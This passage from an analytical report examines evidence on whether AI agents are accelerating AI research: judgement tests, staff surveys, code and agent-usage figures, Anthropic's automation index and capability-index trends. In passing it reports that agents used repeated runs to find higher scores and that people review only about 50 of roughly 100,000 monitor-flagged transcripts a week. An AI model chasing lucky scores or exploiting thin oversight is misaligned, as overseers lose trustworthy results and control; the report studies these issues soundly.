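Together, the two sets give a rough idea of the overall balance. If they represented all of a researcher's decisions, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would break even only if about two-thirds of those decisions were detours, which is more often than any competent researcher goes wrong. However, hindsight also affects the 20% figure. The judge knew that the researcher's move had worked, while nobody had tried the model's alternative, which might have worked as well or better.

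Claude was the judge, so it may have favoured suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic ran the second set to check for this, and the low result there rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's suggestions. A milder preference could still have raised the scores. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, though, a 13-point rise is only about twice what chance alone would typically produce.

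Models do less well when the standard is human judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between human researchers. But researchers' preferences can be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better results.

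### Why the results diverge

Differences between models can't explain most of this, because Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. Differences between the tests must matter more.

The clearest difference is whether the agent has a reliable score to improve. An agent that has one can try many ideas and keep what works, so it needs less foresight. Otherwise, it has to decide what would count as an answer and whether a failed experiment means the idea is bad or the experiment was too small. Opus 4.8 made both decisions poorly in its papers. But a score is not enough if improving it requires methods the agent doesn't already know, which is probably why Epoch's agents made so little progress despite having one.

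An agent that already knows the answer can look inventive when it is only remembering. TasteVal avoids this problem by keeping its tasks secret, and Kirgis and colleagues avoided it by using unpublished work. Epoch's test works only for models trained before the human method appeared, so it needs a new target for almost every generation of models.

A larger budget didn't help agents match people. A TasteVal run cost $282. Epoch's 3,000 chip hours would cost about $7,500 at the same chip price, yet agents did far worse in Epoch's test. The amount of human work the agents were compared against matters more. TasteVal's experts had 40 chip hours, but the unpublished papers took months, which left time to drop bad ideas and come back to good ones. Agents may be better than people at short projects and still worse at long ones, much as METR's time horizons suggest for engineering.

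The tests also differ in how they are judged. An automatic score rewards any method that raises it, including tricks. Expert reviewers can recognise tricks, but they bring their own views on how to approach the question. A model judge is cheap enough to use on hundreds of decisions, but its errors may resemble those of the model it is judging.

Evaluations with several kinds of judge show that agents often fail to judge whether an improvement is real or due to chance. The strongest experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Epoch's agents and Anthropic's supervision agents did repeat runs, but used the variation to find higher scores. The problem becomes more serious as agents run more experiments, because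 more results will look good by luck.

### What would count as automated judgement

A convincing test would make agents choose among research directions and then check how those choices turned out. A company could give several experienced researchers and several agents the same open problem, past results and chip budget. Each would propose and rank experiments without any starting direction from people. The company would use the same coding agents to run the top choices from both groups. It would also run a random sample of the ideas each group had rejected, to estimate how many good ones that group was discarding. People who didn't know where an idea came from would decide whether it had worked, using criteria set beforehand.

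The measure should be the number of improvements per chip hour that still hold on new data and in a much larger model, where the idea from Anthropic's supervision project failed. Agents matching the researchers on this measure across dozens of problems would be strong evidence that AI was taking over research judgement. Companies already run most of the experiments this test needs. They would mainly have to record who proposed each one and let agents choose a random share of them.

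## Surveys of AI researchers

Companies don't yet publish records that compare a researcher's work with and without AI across every kind of task, so surveys ask researchers to make that comparison themselves. Surveys are inexpensive to run and don't require anyone to work without AI. But respondents have to estimate the work they would have done without it, and METR's 2025 trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

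Some studies are mainly about what researchers expect in the future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about what automation might lead to. Surveys of researcher uplift are about how much difference AI makes now.

### METR's survey of technical workers

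Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although its own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. Heavy users of AI reported larger gains. If they were also more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, the reported gains are too high to represent technical workers in general.

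METR asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed, defining value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives the wording of the three value questions. In one, respondents imagined that their team had to replace them with equally skilled people without access to AI, and answered "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" In another, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". In the last, they estimated what fraction of their current value they could produce if AI tools became unavailable, so an answer of one half means an uplift of 2.

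The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and the median for speed was 3. METR designed the question about fractions to match the one about months, but the answers differed noticeably. It also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because several people sharing a job work less efficiently than one, but the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may not have distinguished between the questions as carefully as METR did. The differences matter because, with Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 1.4 makes overall AI progress 14% faster, while an uplift of 2 makes it 31% faster.

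METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the increase of about 54% between the first two dates is right even though both levels are too high. But the 2025 figure comes from memory, and someone impressed by today's agents may remember the old tools as worse than they seemed at the time. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare answers given a year apart.

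### Why speed exceeds value

AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on such a website, and the other 36 on a main project that AI doesn't help with.

| Work | Hours spent | Hours needed without AI | Value, in hours of main-project work |
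|---|---|---|---|
| Main project | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Website | 4 | 120 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 156 | 42 |

The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher could truthfully report working 3.9 times faster. But without AI, the researcher would not have spent 120 hours on the website, and the four hours it took with AI would have gone to the main project. If the website is worth six hours of work on that project, AI has raised the value of the week from 40 hours of project work to 42, an uplift factor of only 1.05.

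A question about speed is therefore ambiguous. AI saved no time on the tasks this researcher would have done anyway. The figure of 3.9 applies only to the new mix of tasks, and METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking of their new mix. The error can also be an underestimate, because AI sometimes makes it possible to do a valuable task that a person could not have done before.

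METR expected a larger gap than the one between 3 and 2. The gap may have been smaller because some respondents were thinking about speed when they answered the value questions.

Estimates of time saved can overstate uplift even when they are based on work records instead of survey answers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without the tool. METR's researcher treated these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift and thought the true values were substantially lower.

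### Reasons to doubt the answers

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial and so adjusted for people's tendency to overestimate their gains. The staff may instead have adjusted too much, or their work may suit AI less well. If METR's favoured explanation is right, the other groups' answers are too high, but people can partly correct the error once they know about it.

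METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the quantity of work had risen more than its value. The other two had given too little detail to judge. Because these were the most extreme answers, they are weak evidence about the accuracy of the median.

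As another check, METR asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which METR considers broadly consistent with large gains, but weak evidence for them. Employers receive much of the benefit of faster work, so an employee might sensibly pay far less than the tools are worth. However, some respondents offered more than their whole salary, as estimated by an AI model.

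### Anthropic's staff polls

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled averages of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was the person's name, so staff knew that their employer could identify their answers. The questionnaire recorded the share of work involving AI a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points, so the 28% average is less precise than it looks.

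Staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including data dashboards and exploratory projects, would not have been done without Claude. That is about 16% of all their work. If these percentages are shares of output and the extra work had no value, the reported uplift of 1.5 would fall to about 1.26.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the best models available to staff at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR. In March 2026, the company polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI.

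The two surveys differ too much for the rise from 1.5 to 4 to be read as a trend. METR describes the March survey as a poll on Slack, the workplace messaging service, while the earlier one was a long questionnaire for a different group of staff. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the March poll, omitting the exact question and how long people spent answering it. If staff were thinking of the speed of their current tasks, an answer of 4 is not far from the median of 3 in METR's survey. It is well above the uplift of 2.4 that Kwa's formula gives for that quarter's code output multiple of 5.8.

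### What a true fourfold uplift would mean

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt reasons that, if the figure were literally true, Anthropic would value AI assistance as much as having its technical staff do everything four times faster without AI, including meetings, thinking and writing. He estimates that this speedup would make overall AI progress 1.75 times faster, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration.

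Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and guessed that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the true figure nearer 1.5 than 4. Evidence of a real fourfold uplift would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3. That would be a large revision to base on a poll with an unpublished question. Progress at 1.75 times its old pace should show in new models' scores, so outsiders could eventually check the claim without relying on staff opinions.

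Anthropic took the poll seriously and said it matched the company's experience of the model. But under Anthropic's own discount, progress would double only at an uplift of about 40, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3. The two positions are compatible if the poll mainly captured staff's general impressions. In that case, the poll's answer is not a suitable input for a formula that requires researcher uplift.

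Anthropic also argued that any acceleration behind Mythos Preview would have come from the earlier models that helped build it, and so would not be evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt calls this argument backward, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Researchers' views at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported only a general impression among its staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. Its November follow-up, a report on the "jagged frontier", included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team in return for three months with frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

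A choice between people and tools resembles a real budget decision, so it may be easier to think about than a multiplier. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, output per person is 1.67 times as high. The equivalent increase in each person's speed is probably smaller, because a team that loses 40% of its staff loses less than 40% of its useful output. It can drop its least valuable projects, and it spends less time on coordination. Answers also depend on whether respondents imagined having no AI or only older models.

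The interviews gave more detail than a single question about productivity could about which parts of the work had changed. Researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. However, people can misremember where an idea came from.

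Scientists outside AI give similar numbers. OpenAI surveyed 251 academic scientists, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI at equal quality, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. It is odd that people doing such different work from AI researchers report almost the same gain as METR's respondents. AI may help both groups equally, or "about twice" may be what people tend to say when they notice a large benefit but can't measure it. The scientists had joined a ChatGPT programme for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

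### What surveys can settle

Surveys are useful for finding where AI doesn't help. In 2025, Anthropic's staff reported the smallest gains in design and planning, and they often did work themselves if it depended on unwritten knowledge of their team's code. Some didn't use Claude for tasks that took under ten minutes. METR's respondents who spent less time coding reported smaller gains, according to the Financial Times, so a company's average also depends on whom it surveys. In its September report, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

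Asking different teams the same question could show whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. If it does, safety work could fall further behind even though both teams are more productive. Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire recorded each person's team and how their role was split between research and engineering, which this comparison requires. The comparison would still be misleading if one team exaggerated more than the other. For example, safety researchers who know METR's work well might give lower answers for the same reason that METR's staff did.

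A survey of individuals cannot establish how much faster a whole company works. If an agent saves an engineer two hours but its code adds three hours to a colleague's review, the engineer will report a gain even though the company has lost an hour. In data from 22,000 developers, published by the software company Faros and cited by the Financial Times, time spent on reviewing and testing rose substantially, and incidents were three times as common as at low levels of AI adoption. Not all of these developers worked at AI companies, but the data illustrate how people can honestly report benefits while colleagues take on extra work.

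### A better survey

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, define it carefully and put the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who can compare many employees' work. Greenblatt would prefer to survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they don't represent the whole staff, ideally through an outside organisation. Managers can see how one person's work burdens others, but may not know how long a task would have taken by hand. A company could ask both groups about the same teams and publish the wording of the questions, the number of people invited and the full range of answers.

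The questions should start with actual work. Respondents could list what they finished last month, mark the items they would have done without AI, and estimate how many hours of ordinary work each extra item was worth. Surveyors could then calculate the total, as in the example of the researcher's website, instead of asking respondents to guess it. The survey would have to be short because many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue.

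METR also suggests giving the answers real consequences. A company could ask how much compensation people would want for losing AI for a month, then remove it for some of them. It could ask the same question about other useful tools, to see whether people also demand implausible sums for those. Asking what the employer would pay would avoid the problem that staff don't receive most of the benefit themselves.

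A company could check its survey against measured results when it gives some teams a new model before others. Suppose the early teams' answers imply that the model makes them 1.5 times as productive as the teams still waiting, but they complete only 1.2 times as many comparable experiments whose results hold up when checked. The company could then estimate how much its staff exaggerate the productivity gain, and repeat the check with each new model to see whether the exaggeration is growing.

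## Usage records from inside AI companies

Companies also keep records of what their coding agents do, and these don't depend on staff imagining a month without AI. But the things that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, are only loosely related to research progress. Measures closer to progress require judging each task, and AI companies usually use another AI model to do that.

### Code written by AI

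In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code was released in February 2025. Anthropic calculates this share by dividing the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all merged lines. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's code, and because some of the remaining lines are in files generated by other programs rather than written by people.

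A high share of AI-written code does not imply an equally high gain in productivity. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code and people wrote as much by hand as before, the company would produce ten times as much code. Redwood Research guessed that the company's engineers would still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. The share also becomes a less useful measure of progress as it approaches 100%, because it can barely rise further however much the agents improve.

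The code output multiple has no such ceiling. Anthropic calculates it from the lines of code merged per engineer per day, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. The company says this rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, though it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, so a recent line may be worth more than one from a few quarters earlier.

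Code volume has also risen steeply outside the AI companies. By mid-2026, GitHub was receiving 275 million code changes a week, or about 14 billion a year, compared with one billion in all of 2025. Some of that growth must come from new users and trivial projects, but it is a reason not to treat a steep rise in code as a sign of faster AI research.

In October 2026, Infobae reported newer figures from Anthropic's securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The May share covered code merged into production, and Anthropic noted then that its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. If "contributions" has that wider meaning, Claude's share may not have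 risen. The meaning is unclear because Anthropic also used "contributed" in the chart of merged code that showed the eightfold increase.

If each engineer produces 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% is still 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. People who now mostly direct and review agents can't be typing that much. So either Claude's share was about 98% or more, or most of the remainder came from automatic file generators, or the two figures cover different code. If file generators explain the gap, they also inflated the multiple.

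The multiple also rose abruptly. It went from 5.8 to 8 between the first and second quarters, a factor of 1.4, and then to 45 in the next quarter, a factor of more than 5. Better models and more agents per person could have caused part of that increase, but a change in what Anthropic counts would explain it more simply. Until the company publishes figures for both quarters using the same definition, 45 is a poor input for Kwa's method of inferring researcher uplift from code volume.

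### Agent hours, spending and experiments

According to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August ratio amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, including subagents and agents running in parallel. The ratio measures running time, so it does not show that agents do three days' worth of a researcher's work. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total, and a faster model that did the same job in half the time would lower it.

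The average also hides large differences between people. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top spenders had reached $23,000 a day by November. If one researcher in ten ran agents for a total of 22 workdays each day and the other nine ran them for one workday each, the average would be 3.1 workdays, even though almost everyone would be working with a single agent. Anthropic's code multiple may have the same problem, because the company describes it as an average in one place and as a typical engineer's output in another.

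OpenAI calculates spending at the prices outside customers pay, which makes amounts comparable between models but probably overstates its own costs. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. OpenAI's November follow-up compares agent usage with labour costs directly. That is more informative than running time, because a company could spend the same money on people. A company that budgets sensibly and spends as much on agents as on salaries must expect the agents to add at least as much as doubling the staff would. But the inference is weak while agents are new. Researchers don't pay for their own usage, and a company may tolerate waste while it learns which uses are worthwhile.

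Experiment counts measure research more directly than the amount of code or agent hours. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with the spread of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a great deal over the period, which could have allowed more experiments even if agents contributed nothing.

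The count also gives a ten-minute trial on a small model the same weight as a week-long run on thousands of chips. August set the record even though OpenAI had restricted reinforcement learning on its newest models for part of the summer after a security incident, so the count probably depends mostly on smaller runs. Agents can easily multiply those, sometimes by repeating near-identical runs, as Epoch's agents did. The average per experimenter may also fall while the total rises, if agents enable people who rarely ran experiments to start running a few. OpenAI could correct for much of this by reporting how many experiments per chip-hour led to a change in a core training run.

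### Which work researchers delegate

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six phases of AI development. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

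OpenAI measures these shares in tokens, which exaggerates the difference between coding and planning. Writing a data-processing program takes thousands of tokens, while the instruction "stop this run and scale up the other one" takes about ten. An agent could therefore make many important decisions without planning becoming a large share of its output. A better record would list decisions, such as which experiments to run next, and note whether a person or an agent proposed each one.

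OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. The classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and looks for evidence of the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several task lengths. The analysis excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably inflates the success rates, because a task with a clear outcome often comes with a test that the agent can use to correct its mistakes.

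Tasks counted as successful even if a human had intervened. Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone. OpenAI has announced that it has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Given how often people intervened, that direction is evidently still substantial. However, a one-sentence correction may save a day, so minutes of human attention per task would be a better measure than the number of interventions.

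In the November results, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, The Rundown AI reported. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, according to Udinmwen, failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

A rough calculation shows how much time agents save at such rates. Suppose a job takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole job by hand.

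| Type of task | Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% | 1.0 hours | 3.1 |
| All delegated two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 2.0 hours | 1.5 |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 2.6 hours | 1.2 |

Failed attempts often produce something useful, which would raise these speedups, but errors that the researcher misses would lower them. Such an error could waste far more than three hours if it spoils an experiment.

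An overall success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. If half of the tasks were checks on training runs and half were complex inference code, agents would succeed at 52%. If checks made up four-fifths of the tasks, the same agents would succeed at 68%. At OpenAI, the mix may be shifting toward harder tasks, since researchers are delegating longer and higher-level work over time. The success rate there could stay flat even if the agents are improving quickly.

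Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer can't say in advance what the answer should look like, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Claude is also used to judge the sessions, and a session counts as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This is stricter than OpenAI's September measure, which includes successes with human help, so the two companies' rates are not comparable. Anthropic's measure can still count flawed work as a success, because the judgment is based only on the session, and a user who doesn't notice a flaw won't correct it.

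### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to show the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. The index uses Epoch's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for August.

| Level | Role of AI | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works alone | None |
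| 4 | Leads under human supervision | About 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates under close direction | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Assists at most | Less than 10% |

In February, the share at level 4 had been below 1%. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is therefore the most interesting one. A researcher who asks for one function at a time and combines the pieces is working at level 3. At level 4, the same researcher might ask for a complete experiment, correct the agent once and approve the result.

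To build the index, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

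This index is a much better measure of automation than the share of code written by AI, because it includes work such as choosing and interpreting experiments. But one Claude model gathers the evidence and another judges it, so the two may share misconceptions about Claude's role. Documents also leave out decisions people make in conversation or in their heads. If people make more of those decisions than agents do, the index overstates how much AI leads.

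The 26% figure is particularly sensitive to errors at the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because so much of the work is at level 3. If the true shares were 10% at level 4 and 80% at level 3, a judge that wrongly promoted one in five level 3 tasks would add 16 percentage points and report 26%. Wrongly demoting one in five level 4 tasks would have a much smaller effect, lowering a true share of 32.5% to 26%.

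The February result is some evidence against the first kind of error. If a third of the work was already at level 3 by then, a judge that wrongly moved one in five of those tasks up to level 4 would have put nearly 7% of the work there, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. Errors may have become more common since, as more tasks moved close to the boundary. The list of tasks comes from July records, so the February ratings must have been made retrospectively, and they depend on how well older documents show who did what. Even so, rating errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

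The weights matter about as much. If AI leads 26 of every 100 categories, counting each category equally gives 26%. Weighting by hours would give 15% if the AI-led categories took half as many hours on average as the others, and 41% if they took twice as many.

There is also no obviously correct set of hours to use as weights. People spend little time on a task once agents lead it, so weighting by current human hours understates automation. Using hours from before AI avoids this, but they don't exist for tasks that nobody would have done by hand. Counting each task once gives a quick clean-up job the same weight as choosing the method for the next model. Reporting the index under several sets of weights would show whether the trend depends on the weights.

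Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that checking the index from outside would require a method that companies share and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model. In a simple version, the staff who did the work and a rival model could each rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If both agreed with Claude on which tasks were at level 4, the choice of rater would matter much less.

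Even an accurate index would not determine researcher uplift. Suppose that, of work that took people 100 hours before AI, 26 hours' worth is now at level 4, 64 hours' worth is at level 3 and 10 hours' worth is unchanged. If level 4 tasks now take a tenth of the human time and level 3 tasks take half, the work takes 44.6 hours and uplift is 2.2. If level 3 tasks are only 1.2 times faster, the work takes 65.9 hours and uplift falls to 1.5. Cutting the human time for level 4 tasks to zero would change either result by less than 10%. Uplift therefore depends mainly on how much faster people complete level 3 tasks, which attract less attention than the 26% at level 4.

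The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures puts half of the work at level 4 by about February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve gives October 2026. Full automation would go further, because a person still supervises and approves every task at level 4. The data include no work at level 5 yet, so they show no trend towards removing that person.

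### Code review, compute and the work that remains

Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. If an engineer spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024, reviewing 8 times as much at the same speed would take 32 hours a week. Reviewing 45 times as much would take 180 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

So if the multiple of 45 is anywhere near right, people can't be reading most of the code as carefully as they did in 2024. They must be skimming it, checking a small part of it or relying on the automated reviewer. A growing queue of unreviewed changes would show that people are holding up the work, but a company can shorten the queue by reviewing less. The length of the queue is therefore informative only alongside the number of changes that later cause an incident or have to be undone. If both fall while code output grows, agents have probably relieved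 the bottleneck, but if the queue shrinks while incidents rise, the company has postponed the work.

Human attention is also scarce for monitoring agents. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people look at roughly the 50 highest-priority ones.

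Compute is the other obvious limit, and OpenAI's summer restrictions show how chip use shifted when access to one model was tightened. On 7 August, the company moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

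Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if a shortage of chips were limiting research. But free chips are easy to fill, and the new experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they replaced. A company could measure the shortage better by recording how long approved experiments wait for chips. If agents write experiment code faster and the wait gets longer, compute has become the tighter constraint.

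OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. This would be a useful sign of acceleration, because the change in share can be used to estimate the speedup. Suppose choosing research directions used to take 4 hours of a 40-hour project and now takes up a quarter of researchers' time. If AI has not sped up this task and each project still needs 4 hours of it, a whole project now takes 16 hours, and uplift is 40 divided by 16, or 2.5. Under these assumptions, uplift is the task's new share of time divided by its old share.

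The calculation fails if researchers change how they work. They might spend the saved time choosing directions more carefully, which would make uplift look too high. Or they might run more experiments per project, so the share of time spent choosing directions stays the same even though research has sped up. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the shares would not change at all. OpenAI's November follow-up tracks how researchers spend their time, and such records are much more useful alongside the number of projects completed and the number of experiments each one required.

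For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data for bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed none that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. This need not contradict Anthropic's complaint about code review. Review can slow the work today without limiting how fast it can go later, if agents become good enough at reviewing that people can stop reading the code.

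## Trends in model capability and the estimate that progress has doubled

Agents can do much of the work at an AI company without making its models improve any faster, so the most direct evidence of faster progress comes from the models' test scores over time. No single benchmark covers a long enough period, because tests that distinguished 2023 models from one another are now too easy, and today's tests would have been too hard for those older models. A capability index covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks into one score.

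### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ. Each test item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

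probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results.

Suppose an old model gets 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test and gets 60%. If a is 1 for both tests, the formula puts the new model 1.8 units above the old one and the hard test 3.6 units above the easy one. It also predicts that the new model would get 98% on the easy test, so the new model doesn't need to take it. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare other models that have no test in common.

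Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and even those depend on the formula. Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points.

Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, AECI, includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

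### Detecting a steeper slope

The best scores on these indices have tended to rise in a straight line, so faster progress appears as a steeper line. Anthropic fits one line to the scores before a break and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

However, two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, even if the trend has not changed. Epoch's 2026 analysis therefore fits eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a given date, checks their predictions against the next six months of results, then adds another result and repeats. For three of the four measures examined, a pair of lines described the scores best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

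The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers.

Epoch AI had earlier found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. The pace therefore nearly doubled once without coding agents, so a steeper trend alone does not show that coding agents caused it. More compute, a new training method, a burst of hiring or heavier training on the skills that benchmarks test could each make the trend steeper.

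A single unusually good model can also make progress appear to have sped up. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one very large model adds another 14, that year's gain is 29 points, nearly double the usual rate. But the index would rise by only 15 points the following year. Distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change requires data from several later models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

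METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 included some of those later models because Anthropic shared scores for models it had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

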